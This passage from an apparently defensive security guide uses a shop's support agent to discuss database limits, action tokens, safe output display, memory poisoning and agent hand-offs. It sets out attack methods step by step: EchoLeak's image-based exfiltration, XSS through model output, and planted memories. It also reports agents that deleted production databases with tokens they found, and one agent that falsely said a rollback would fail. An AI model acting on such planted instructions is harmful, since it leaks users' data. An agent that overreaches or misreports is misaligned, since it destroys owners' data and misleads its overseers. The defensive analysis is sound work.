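| `status = 'damaged'` | The status is false if the customer lied | None of these limits |

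A template that accepts one order number and one status would prevent everything except the false status. A read-only account would block the whole statement, including the change the staff member wanted. A preview would show the new account number and the extra orders, but only a careful reviewer would notice them. If all of these failed, the shop could recover the old values from a backup.

### Rules that follow data through a query

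None of these limits depends on who wrote the text in a record. For example, a customer's delivery note may contain planted instructions, and a query the shop permits can bring the note into the model's context. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) propose in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* that databases enforce rules about how data flows through each query. Their early policy language is called FlowGuard.

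To prevent prompt injection, every row gets an attribute called `sanitized`. It starts as false for anything that a user or an agent writes, and becomes true after a check such as a person's review or a pattern match. If the shop keeps delivery notes in their own table, the rule is:

```
POLICY OVER delivery_notes
CONSTRAINT bool_and(sanitized)
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

The function `bool_and` returns true only if every row that contributed to a result has the value true. FlowGuard determines which rows contributed from the result's provenance, a record of how the query combined them. Suppose a query joins an order $a$ to its two notes, $n_1$ and $n_2$, and counts the notes. The provenance of the count is

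$$a \times n_1 + a \times n_2,$$

where $\times$ stands for joining rows and $+$ for merging them into one result. If nobody has checked $n_2$, FlowGuard drops the count from the results, although a number could hardly carry an instruction. The attribute also applies to a whole row. If the notes were in the `orders` table and the rule covered that table, an unchecked note would hide the order's price as well.

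Recording provenance for every row can slow a query by orders of magnitude. FlowGuard instead rewrites the query to test the condition as it runs. Summers and colleagues measured FlowGuard's overhead on part of TPC-H, a standard database benchmark. Most queries took about as long as they did without a policy, and some were faster. Two methods that recorded provenance first had at least ten times the overhead. The test used a single policy, which dropped results based on fewer than 1,500 rows, so the overhead of enforcing hundreds of policies is still unknown.

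FlowGuard can also control changes to records. One example rule allows a user's status to change only from "Created" to "Verified", and the shop could use a similar rule to stop an order from going from "refunded" back to "paid". Another example rule hides from public users any figure based on fewer than three people. That rule wouldn't stop the subtraction in the village example, because each total covers at least eleven customers and FlowGuard checks one query at a time. Summers and colleagues list rules that span several queries as an open problem.

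The injection rule is only as reliable as the check that sets `sanitized` to true. A text filter would be a weak check, because Nasr and colleagues easily bypassed the ones they tested.

### When a record changes after the check

Seconds or minutes can pass between an agent reading a record and acting on it. Suppose the agent reads that order A1042 cost 40 euros and has not been refunded. While the model is writing the refund call, a staff member refunds the order by hand. The agent's call would then refund the customer a second time, even though it would have passed every check a moment earlier.

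The shop therefore has to test the conditions again when it makes the change. The simplest way is to include them in the statement that records the refund:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE orders
SET refunded = 40
WHERE order_id = 'A1042' AND refunded = 0
  AND price >= 40 AND paid_from = 'ACC-2210';
COMMIT;
```

If a staff member has already refunded the order, the statement changes no rows, and the shop's code stops before contacting the payment company. Reading the row and then updating it within one transaction isn't necessarily safe, because under PostgreSQL's default settings another transaction can change the row between the two steps unless the code locks it. The payment happens outside the database, so the shop should also send the payment company a unique refund number that lets it recognise a repeated request.

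Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, applies this principle to tool calls in general. When the system approves an action, it issues a single-use token, which Shu calls a witness. Leaving out a step that puts the data into a standard format, the token is

$$\tau = \mathrm{MAC}_k(a \,\|\, \pi(z_q) \,\|\, n).$$

Here $a$ is the exact action and $z_q$ is the security-relevant state at the time of approval. The function $\pi$ selects the facts that justify the action, $n$ is a single-use number, and $\|$ joins the pieces together. $\mathrm{MAC}_k$ produces an authentication code that nobody can forge without the secret key $k$. Immediately before the action takes effect, trusted code at the sink checks the token against the current state. If the action or any selected fact has changed, the trusted code blocks the action. Otherwise, it carries out the action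 and marks $n$ as used in the same step.

Shu tested the mechanism on 10,302 actions that agents had proposed on AgentDojo, simulating changes between approval and execution. These changes made 4,403 of the actions invalid. The mechanism blocked all of them and allowed all 5,899 that were still valid. Checking only at approval let every invalid action through. Tokens tied only to the action let through 60.5% of the invalid actions, and tokens tied only to the authorisation state let through 39.0%.

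The mechanism can't react to facts that $\pi$ leaves out. On a broader set of 2,560 attacks from the test set of a rival system, CONTINUITY, it allowed 25% of the invalid effects. Many of these depended on facts it didn't track, such as the origin of data. CONTINUITY allowed none, though the test set was its own. Shu selected facts for this test that included who had authorised the action and under which policy. The shop would have to add the order's price, refunded amount and paying account.

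The mechanism also does not help if the action was already harmful when the system approved it. In the original AgentDojo runs, the attack success rate was 1.6% both with and without it. The delay it adds is small, with a median of about 21 milliseconds when the system had to keep a lasting record of used tokens.

### Databases that agents deleted

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software-building platform Replit deleted one of investor Jason Lemkin's databases during a freeze on changes. According to SFist (2025), the agent had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", so the preview requirement was only an instruction to the model. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent said a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data.

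The agent was working in development but had permission to change the live production database. Replit's chief executive called this unacceptable, and the company began automatically separating development and production databases and added a planning-only mode. If the agent had been able to write only to a development copy, Lemkin would have lost only test data.

In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a credentials problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups on the volume.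 The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. When people arrived to collect cars the next morning, the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

Crane had created the token to manage domain names, but it gave access to everything in the account. He writes that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to the test environment would probably have prevented the deletion.

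Soft deletion would have made the agent's deletion of the storage volume reversible. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the API the agent used deleted them immediately. Railway later recovered the data and added the same delay to the API. A read-only database account would not have helped, because the agent deleted the storage underneath the database without sending a query. The shop therefore also has to keep its hosting credentials where the agent can't access them.

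The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July 2026 deletion, as told by a developer who had given Claude Opus 5 direct access to a personal website's database. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a harmless-sounding command that compares database structures and first empties a temporary copy. The agent named the production database as that copy, so the command reset all 22 tables. A search for commands containing "delete" or "drop" would have missed this one, but a database account without the right to drop tables would have blocked it.

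Backups can fail as well. In February 2026, an agent deleted the infrastructure behind the course platform DataTalks.Club, including the database and its automatic backups. The platform's owner, alexeyondata, writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* about letting the agent run Terraform without reviewing every step. Terraform is a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. The agent loaded an old file that described the production system, then ran a command that destroyed everything listed in it. Amazon found a copy that the owner couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

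Deletion protection, which the owner has since switched on, would probably have stopped the command. The owner also keeps separate backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a program builds a new database from the latest automatic backup and runs a simple query to check that it works.

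## Text shown to people

Besides calling tools, the support agent writes replies to customers and summaries for staff. A browser or mail program displays this text, and then a person reads it and decides what to do. The program may run code or contact an outside server while it renders the page, and the person may send money or close a complaint because of a false statement.

### Harm before anyone reads

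Browsers build pages from HTML, which uses tags in angle brackets to mark headings, links, images and scripts. If an application inserts a model's text into a page unchanged, the browser can't tell the model's tags from the developer's, so it runs any script in the text as part of the application, with the signed-in user's access.

In late 2024, the chat site of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek ran scripts that appeared in its model's output. Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI* describes a test in which an uploaded document contained an encoded script and asked the model to decode it. The model printed the decoded script, and the page ran it. The script could read the token that kept the user signed in, which was enough to take over the account. DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day after discussing it with the researcher.

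Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) reports a similar flaw in a bank's chatbot that could look up a customer's transactions. Here the attacker could deliver the text without the customer's help, because anyone can send a bank transfer with a short message attached. Payment rules forbid angle brackets in that message, so it can't normally carry a script. The researchers wrote placeholders instead, split them over two transfers of one cent each, and asked the model to turn them back into brackets. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the model wrote out a working script, which ran in the customer's banking session. In the recorded demonstration, the customer's question repeated some of the instructions, so the attack did not rely on the transfers alone. Once the script ran, the bank's extra login checks were the only remaining protection for the money.

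In both cases the model did the decoding. A filter looking for scripts in the incoming text could not have found any, because the script did not exist until the model wrote it. The bank fixed the problem on the output side, and two days after the report its chatbot was encoding its answers so that the browser displayed a tag as ordinary characters.

An image can leak data without any script. A page contains only the image's address, so the browser requests the image from the server at that address. If planted text makes the model write an address that includes a customer's phone number, the request sends the number to whoever runs the server. The server doesn't need to send back a picture, and the reader sees a broken image at most.

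### EchoLeak

The best-known attack of this kind was against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. The security group Aim Labs discovered it and named it EchoLeak. According to the discoverers' own account, Ravia's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), the attacker only had to send an email. The attack then worked as follows:

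1. The email contained instructions worded as if for the employee who received it, and it never mentioned AI. Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections let it through.
2. The email repeated the instructions under headings about everyday subjects, such as leave of absence, so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions.
3. When the employee asked Copilot such a question, the email entered the model's context alongside internal documents. The instructions told the model to put the most sensitive information it could find into a web address.
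4. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it recognised only the usual way of writing them. Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, also lets a writer put the address on a separate line, and Copilot left those links in place.
5. The same notation works for images. By asking for an image, the attacker no longer needed the employee to click on anything.
6. Copilot's page had a Content Security Policy, a list of addresses from which the browser may load content. The attacker's server was not on the list. A Microsoft Teams service was, and it would fetch any address it received, so the browser contacted Teams and Teams passed the data to the attacker.

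The email also included an instruction never to refer to it, with compliance given as the reason, so Copilot did not name it as a source. Anything in the model's context could leak, including the chat history and the files Copilot had retrieved.

Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. It stated that nobody had exploited the flaw, that Microsoft had fully mitigated it, and that users did not need to act. According to a later case study, Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft deployed the fix on its own servers in May, and both published on 11 June. The advisory doesn't explain the fix, but Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. They add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options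 to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts.

The developer Simon Willison had seen similar leaks in a dozen other products. Willison (2025) attributes them to what he calls the "lethal trifecta", in which a system has access to private data, reads text from attackers and can send data out. An office assistant can hardly work without the first two, so the third is usually the easiest to remove.

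Microsoft had tried to close this gap with a link filter and a list of addresses, but the filter recognised only one link notation, and the list did not account for what the services at those addresses would do.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another leak from the same product a year later. The attack started when an employee clicked a link to Microsoft's own site. The link contained a search request, which Copilot treated as instructions. Copilot converted HTML in its answers into harmless text only after the model had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so by then it had already requested an image in the answer. The request went to Bing, which was on the list of permitted addresses and fetched the attacker's address on the browser's behalf. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed this flaw on its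 servers too, and that Varonis demonstrated the attack but had not seen it used in practice.

### Making the display safe

These incidents suggest four rules for whatever program displays a model's text. None of them covers every case.

| Rule | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Encode HTML so that tags appear as ordinary characters | The scripts in the DeepSeek and bank cases | Markdown images, which the application itself converts into HTML |
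| If some HTML has to stay, remove scripts, frames, forms and anything else that can run | Most hidden scripts | Ordinary links and images |
| Load no images or other outside content automatically | The click-free version of EchoLeak, and SearchLeak | A link that the reader clicks |
| Allow only listed addresses | Links and images that point to the attacker's own server | A listed service that fetches any address it receives |

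The rules have to apply as text is displayed, even while the answer is still arriving. Varonis recommends this, as well as checking the list for services that fetch user-supplied addresses. Such a service was easy to overlook in Copilot's list because the list included whole families of Microsoft addresses.

Microsoft (2025) distinguishes defences that lower the chance of an attack from those that guarantee a particular attack will fail. A classifier for suspicious emails only makes attacks less likely. Loading no images guarantees that data cannot leave through an image, whatever the model writes, but data can still leave through a link or a tool call.

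For the shop, the screen where staff read the agent's summaries is the riskier one. The agent may have looked up several customers' details, and a malicious email could make it put those details in an image address. Staff don't need pictures in these summaries, so the screen can show everything as plain text.

The shop can't control how customers' mail programs display its replies, so it has to clean each reply before sending it. Converting the reply to plain text removes scripts and images, but many mail programs turn written web addresses into links, so the shop's code should also delete every address except those of its own order pages.

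### When the reader has the authority

Cleaning the text does not remove false claims from it. Suppose the dishonest email makes the agent write in a summary that a manager has approved a goodwill payment of 2,000 euros and that staff should send it by hand. The agent makes no tool call, so the limit in its refund function does not apply. A staff member who believes the summary makes the payment under their own authority, as Hardy's compiler acted under its own licence. Writing the summary is therefore in effect a privileged action, even though it requires no special permission.

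Model output can also trick customers into acting for an attacker, for example by paying an invented customs fee, following a link to a false login page or replying with a password. Microsoft warns that an agent with access to email could send phishing links on a real user's behalf, and that the messages would pass the standard checks for forged senders because those checks establish only which account sent a message.

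A false message can also do harm without an attacker, by making someone stop checking. If Jason Lemkin had believed Replit's agent when it said a rollback would not work, he would have given up on records that still existed.

### How often people notice

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when an agent working for them deceives them. Its 303 participants came from Prolific, a website for paid research. Most had a university degree, 87% used language models frequently or every day, and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs.

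The researchers built nine realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email and booking a trip, and each participant did three of them with an agent's help. Every task contained an attack. In the travel task, a doctored tool description made the agent inflate a competitor's price. In the email task, the agent sent out private information and then deleted the evidence. Afterwards, participants answered neutral questions about whether they had noticed anything unusual.

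The researchers also compared three kinds of warning. With a single notice at the start, participants noticed something wrong in 8.6% of cases. A reminder beside every response raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted the work until the participant acknowledged it raised it to 25.0%. Fewer could explain what had gone wrong (2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alert).

The 8.6% appears to be a share of tasks, although the paper describes it as a share of participants. Across all their tasks and all three warnings, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something. The paper also reports group sizes inconsistently, with about 100 people per warning in the method description but 183 with the notice and 60 with each of the others in the results. The comparison between warnings is therefore less certain than the general finding that most people missed most attacks.

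Technical experience did not help. With the notice, participants with advanced technical expertise noticed 6.8% of attacks and the others noticed 9.6%. Participants who felt sure they could spot problems did about as well as those who did not. Participants rated the medical task as the most serious but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it.

The alert helped most where checking was easy. Detection rose from 9.8% with the notice to 50% with the alert for a web search with cited sources, and from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter. For the email and travel tasks, which took more work to check, detection reached only 15% with the alert. These figures may be optimistic because the researchers had planted the attacks and showed the alert when the agent's output was suspicious. A real product would have to detect an attack before it could warn anyone.

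Many participants who missed the attacks also said they trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, apparently because they took the warnings as a sign of a careful system. The study didn't include an honest agent, so it can't show how often people would suspect one. Participants might also have been more careful if their own money had been at stake.

### Saying that a model wrote it

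The simplest signal a message can carry is that a model wrote it. In the EU, disclosing this is now partly a legal duty under Article 50 of the AI Act, which covers transparency and has applied since 2 August 2026. People have a right to know that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. FEDIL's *AI Act update*, a briefing by Luxembourg's industry federation, gives customer-service chatbots as an example.

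Article 50 also requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect its origin. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that new systems had to comply from 2 August, while those already on the market had until 2 December 2026. According to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*, that extension, which has now ended, was the only one that the amending law, the Digital Omnibus, granted under Article 50.

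COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that businesses must also disclose when they use AI to create deep fakes or text on matters of public interest. An ordinary refund reply presumably would not count as text on a matter of public interest. FEDIL reports that breaches of Article 50 can cost up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points to guidelines that the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, which detail who has to do what.

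The shop's mail software should add the disclosure to every reply, because a model could leave it out. But the disclosure is a weak defence against false messages. Only 24% of the participants who received the one-time notice in *Are You Sure?* confirmed having seen it. A customer who does read the disclosure still can't tell from it whether the refund went through.

### Saying where each statement comes from

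A reader can check a statement more easily if the message gives its source. In the staff summary, "the parcel arrived damaged" comes from the customer's email, and "the order cost 40 euros" comes from the order database. Unless the summary names these sources, the two statements look equally reliable, and the staff member can't tell that only the customer has reported the damage.

These labels should come from the software that fetches material for the model, not from the model itself. In EchoLeak, a sentence in the attacker's email was enough to keep that email out of Copilot's references. The fetching software can list every email and record in the context regardless of what the model writes. This list shows what could have influenced the summary, but not which item led to a particular sentence.

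Claims about completed work need a stronger basis. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for the screens on which people approve an agent's actions, and it would suit ordinary messages too. A trusted recorder stores the calls the agent made, with their arguments and effects. Software then uses this record, never the agent's own description, to write a short statement of what happened. Each statement links to the events that support it. Where the record is incomplete, the screen shows a gap, because missing evidence doesn't establish whether an action was safe or harmful.

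### "Your refund has been issued"

After handling the complaint about order A1042, the support agent might write to the customer, "Your refund has been issued." This could be false if the refund function rejected the call, if the payment company accepted the request and later refused it, or if the model wrote the reply without making the call. In each case the customer stops asking, a staff member closes the complaint, and nobody looks at the payment record until the customer complains again.

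If the agent makes the opposite mistake and reports that a refund failed when it went through, a staff member may send a second one by hand.

The shop can avoid both by having its own code write the sentence about the refund. The code looks up the payment record just before the reply goes out and picks the matching text:

| Payment record for order A1042 | Sentence in the reply |
|---|---|
| The payment company confirmed a transfer | "We sent 40 euros to the account ending in 2210 on 4 December." |
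| The shop sent a request and has no answer yet | "We have requested a refund of 40 euros. It is not complete yet." |
| The payment company refused the request | "We could not complete your refund. A colleague will contact you." |
| No request exists | No sentence about a refund |

The confirmed version of the message includes the refund amount and the last digits of the account, because "issued" would also be true of a refund sent to the wrong person. A customer who doesn't recognise the account can object at once. A refund request that gets no response needs its own wording, because treating it as a failure could lead to a second refund.

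The model can still write the apology and answer the customer's other questions, but it could contradict the code's sentence in the next line, perhaps by promising a further 2,000 euros. A search for words such as "refund" would catch only some of these promises. For messages about money, the shop can use fixed text throughout, let the model choose only which message to send, and have the code check that choice against the payment record.

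Fixed text would not help much if the model could imitate it. On the staff screen, the payment status should appear in a separate panel that the model can't write to. An email has no such panel, so the reply can refer the customer to the order page on the shop's website, which displays the payment record directly. Checking there takes one step, and in *Are You Sure?* people caught far more when checking was that easy.

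## Stored memory and messages between agents

Some of the support agent's text goes to a model instead of a person. The same model may retrieve it from stored notes weeks later, or another agent may receive it when taking over part of the work. The harm occurs when a model later treats the text as reliable, so a check at the time of writing finds little to block.

### How a claim becomes a fact

Suppose the dishonest email includes the sentence "please send all my refunds to ACC-7731". Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe how memory can carry such a sentence from one session to the next:

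$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t).$$

Here $M_t$ is the content of memory after session $t$, $\tau_t$ is the record of that session and $x_t$ is the user's request. The function $U$ stands for whatever the memory system does to save things, and $\rho$ for how it searches them. The search result $c_t$ enters the model's context together with the request. In the shop, this works as follows:

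1. Write: when the session ends, the memory system receives a record containing the staff member's request, the model's messages, the tool calls and the tool results, including the email. A model condenses all this into a note: "Customer 58's refunds go to ACC-7731."
2. Storage: the note sits beside others that staff dictated. Some systems merge or link related notes, so the sentence may end up inside an older, genuine one.
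3. Retrieval: three weeks later, the customer returns a kettle, and a staff member asks for a refund. The memory system searches for customer 58 and finds the note.
4. Use: the software puts the note in front of the staff member's request. The model treats the account number as something the shop already knows and copies it into the refund call.

The claim's origin is usually lost in the first step, because the note records what a stranger wrote in the email as fact, without a source. By the time of the refund, the email is no longer in the context, so a filter on incoming mail has nothing to examine.

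An attacker may be able to plant a memory without sending an email. Microsoft (2026) describes links that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, including instructions to remember something. Most major assistants support such links, so one click by the user can be enough to plant the memory.

### One planted instruction, many later tasks

Yang and colleagues built 155 sequences of tasks from AgentDojo, covering office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. Each task ran in a new session, and only the agent's memory and the simulated mailboxes and accounts carried over. They planted one instruction in one tool result, usually in the first session, and did not intervene again. They tested five open-source memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna.

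The table covers the 93 sequences that stayed within one kind of work. For the last column, a model had rewritten the planted text for each memory system, using feedback from practice runs.

| Memory system | Planted text entered memory | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that served the attacker | The same, with rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
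| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Most of the systems saved the planted text almost every time, so the differences between them arose after storage. Graphiti did best because its searches return short statements about how things are related, which often left out the instruction. Mem0 uses a model to extract facts from each session, which sometimes dropped the instruction before it was saved. Neither design was meant as a defence, and rewriting the planted text got more of it into Mem0.

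Monitoring the agent only on the day the email arrives is a poor way to detect attacks that take effect later. With the Mem0 memory system, rewriting the text cut the attack's immediate success rate from 21.0% to 9.7%, while its success rate in later tasks rose from 7.9% to 21.0%.

Planted notes also multiply, because when the agent acts on one, memory stores a record of that session, and the action can later look like a precedent. With A-MEM and the rewritten text, 63% of the sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved at least one such record. Deleting the original note would not have removed these records.

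These agents started with empty memories, which helps the attacker. In another test, Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations into memory and mixed the kinds of work. The share of later tasks that served the attacker fell to at most 5.3%, and to zero with Letta. But with Memora, 45% of the sequences still contained at least one such task. The shop's agent would have a full memory, as in this test, but it does only one kind of work, which made attacks more successful, so its risk probably lies between the two sets of figures.

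### Planting a memory without the user noticing

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an email can plant a false memory in an agent. The researchers sent each attack as one email among ordinary ones, through a real mail server. They counted it as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, didn't reveal this in its reply, and behaved differently in a later session because of it. The reply matters because a user who sees the agent save a false note can delete it.

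The researchers wrote 108 cases and kept 56 for testing. When the agent checked the inbox on its own schedule, 87.5% of attacks succeeded on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and 71.4% succeeded on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a user had asked the agent to check, the figures were 75.0% and 48.2%. Simple hand-written attacks never succeeded against either model. A model that the researchers had trained on a practice agent wrote the successful emails.

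The figures probably overstate how often a saved memory changes behaviour, because Zhang and colleagues started with 200 cases and kept only those in which the false memory misled OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 when placed directly in storage. That selection doesn't explain why the agents saved the memories so readily. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) also reports that assistants running GPT-5.5 stored fabricated memories about the user in up to 99.8% of cases.

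Existing defences missed many of the attacks. A filter called DataSentinel missed 91.6% of the malicious emails. AgentDoG, which examines everything the agent did, missed 93.5% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40.4% of those on the Claude agent.

Results were better when the user added "tell me what you checked and what actions you took", which cut complete attack success on OpenClaw from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so someone had to read the reply and delete the note. The request also relies on the model reporting its actions accurately, and 23.2% of attacks on the Claude agent still succeeded. The shop could get the same benefit more reliably if the notes store itself showed staff every new entry.

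### Keeping claims and facts apart

The evidence for defences is thin. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) found no earlier work that proposed a defence against poisoning through tool results and measured its cost in usefulness. The measures below therefore rest mostly on how the attacks work. Applied together, they might turn the note about customer 58 into this:

```json
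{
  "subject": "customer 58",
  "kind": "claim",
  "text": "Asks for refunds to go to ACC-7731",
  "source": "outside email, 4 December 2026",
  "expires": "2027-01-03",
  "confirmed_by": null
}
```

As with the source labels in staff summaries, the shop's software, not the model, has to fill in each note's source. This is easy if the software processes each email separately. If a model condenses a whole session, nobody can tell which input produced which sentence, so the note should be labeled with the least trusted source in the session. Copies of the note need the same label, which is harder to maintain across many sessions.

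The `kind` field separates claims from instructions. The agent may save what a customer asked for, but standing instructions such as "approve refunds without checking" belong in a file that only staff can edit. This separation alone would not protect the kettle refund, because a false account number does harm even when it is stored as a claim.

Expiry limits how long a false note can cause harm. In *MemoryDojo*, attacks on four of the five systems weakened as sessions passed, but Letta still did what the attacker wanted in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. The expiry period should start from the date of the original email, because otherwise each copy would get a later expiry date.

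Notes that affect payments need confirmation before they take effect. The customer could confirm the new account after signing in to the shop's website, or a staff member could call the phone number already on file. Replying to the email would prove nothing, because the thief would answer. A refund function that looks up the account that made the payment in the payment records would not use the note.

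Scanning notes for suspicious text is a weaker measure. According to Yang and colleagues, *MemPoison* (Gao, 2026) showed that filters admit records that become harmful only in combination or after a later trigger. For example, two notes might each look like normal shop business, one giving ACC-7731 as a customer's newest account and the other telling the agent to use the newest account on file.

The shop could also save fewer notes. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit. But saving fewer notes makes the agent less helpful, and *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, 2026) calls for defences that protect memory updates without removing useful adaptation. Confirming only payment details is a reasonable compromise, since a wrong note about a customer's preferred delivery time does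 little harm.

### Conversation history from outside

Conversation history is also a form of memory, and some applications let the caller supply it. A shop's chat page, for instance, might keep the conversation in the customer's browser and send all of it back with each new message. The customer can then edit the record of what the agent said and did.

The documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents in Python and TypeScript, warns developers about this. A message history can contain tool calls and tool results as well as text. If the last message in a supplied history contains a tool call, the Python version runs that tool without calling the model first, so whoever wrote the message chooses both the tool and its arguments.

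A customer could therefore end the conversation with a call to `issue_refund` for 2,000 euros. Training the model to resist injections would not help, because no model reads the call before it runs. A limit inside the refund function would still stop it.

The reliable fix is for the shop to keep the history on its own server, in storage only its application can write to, and to accept only new text from the browser. For applications that must accept outside history, Strands Agents provides code that strips tool calls from the end of that history. The code has to repeat this step until the last message contains no tool calls, because the message before a removed one may also contain a tool call.

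The rest of the history is still unsafe after these calls are stripped. A customer could insert a false tool result, such as an order lookup showing a price of 2,000 euros, and the model could not detect that the lookup never happened.

### From a planning model to an executing model

Some agents use one model to plan and another to carry out the plan. In the architect mode of the coding agent Aider, an architect model describes changes to a program and an editor model makes them. One of the flaws that Lv and colleagues reported, CVE-2026-10175, is in this hand-off.

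VulDB's *paul-gauthier aider 0.86.3 Code Injection* (2026) reproduces the original report of a successful test attack. The attacker put an instruction in a project's README file. Aider's architect model read the file and wrote the attacker's code into its plan. Aider passed the plan to the editor model, which added a backdoor to `auth.py`. The backdoor read `.env`, where developers often keep passwords and keys, and sent the contents to the attacker. Aider then committed the change automatically.

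The editor model received the plan as a message to act on, much like a user's request, with no sign that part of it came from the README. The attack therefore needed no instruction that the editor would recognise as coming from an outside source.

Aider also skipped its usual processing of user input at this point. Lv and colleagues describe the skipped step as a protection that validates the architect's output. According to the VulDB report, the step handles slash commands, file mentions and web addresses, so it would probably not have recognised a backdoor in ordinary code. Turning it on might even add a risk if a slash command planted in the plan then ran.

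Public records are a poor guide to this flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-10175*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists `auth.py` as part of Aider, but it was the file under attack. OSV's *CVE-2026-10175* (2026) gives a severity score of 2.1, which is low for an attack that can steal a project's passwords. A developer who sorts vulnerabilities by score could easily skip it.

If the shop splits its agent this way, the planner might read the dishonest email and write "refund 2,000 euros to ACC-7731" as the next step. As in PACE, the refund check should take its limits from the staff member's original request, not from the planner's version of it.

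### When every agent leaves the check to another

A team of agents can check less than a single agent would. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders, all running the same model. It used five Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The researchers had made it impossible to do both, so the result showed which goal the agents favoured.

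With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' software caught sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the other two models. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a team's good result on one task is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

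The researchers attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, and these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of that difference.

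That share is less certain than the gap itself. A Claude model identified the behaviours from transcripts and had access to the outcome of each run, although it had to support its judgements with quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling all eight coders that they were personally responsible for safety. Naming one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file, raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average. Combining the lead with a safety specification written by the project manager raised it by 32 points. This was the most reliable arrangement across tasks, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 in the news task.

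If the shop uses separate agents to read emails, issue refunds and write replies, each could reasonably assume that another had compared the account number with the order. The shop should make one agent responsible for checking the whole case and give it the power to stop the case. However, the study had no attackers, and the agent responsible for checking can also be misled if it reads the dishonest email.

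### What an Agent2Agent message authorises

Agents from different companies can also work together through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that lets them exchange tasks without access to each other's internal workings. The Agentic AI Foundation describes four main objects in A2A. An agent card lists what an agent can do and how to reach it, a task is a unit of work, a message carries text or data, and an artifact is a task's output.

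Suppose the courier company's agent sends the support agent a message confirming that the parcel for order A1042 arrived damaged and asking for a refund of 2,000 euros. The message can start or continue a task, but it does not authorise the refund. An early version of the A2A specification required the receiving server to authenticate every request, using credentials that the sender obtains outside the protocol. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that version 1.0 also requires an authorisation check on every operation, limited to what that caller may access. The shop has to decide whether the courier may request refunds.

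Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, sets out several limits that are easy to overlook:

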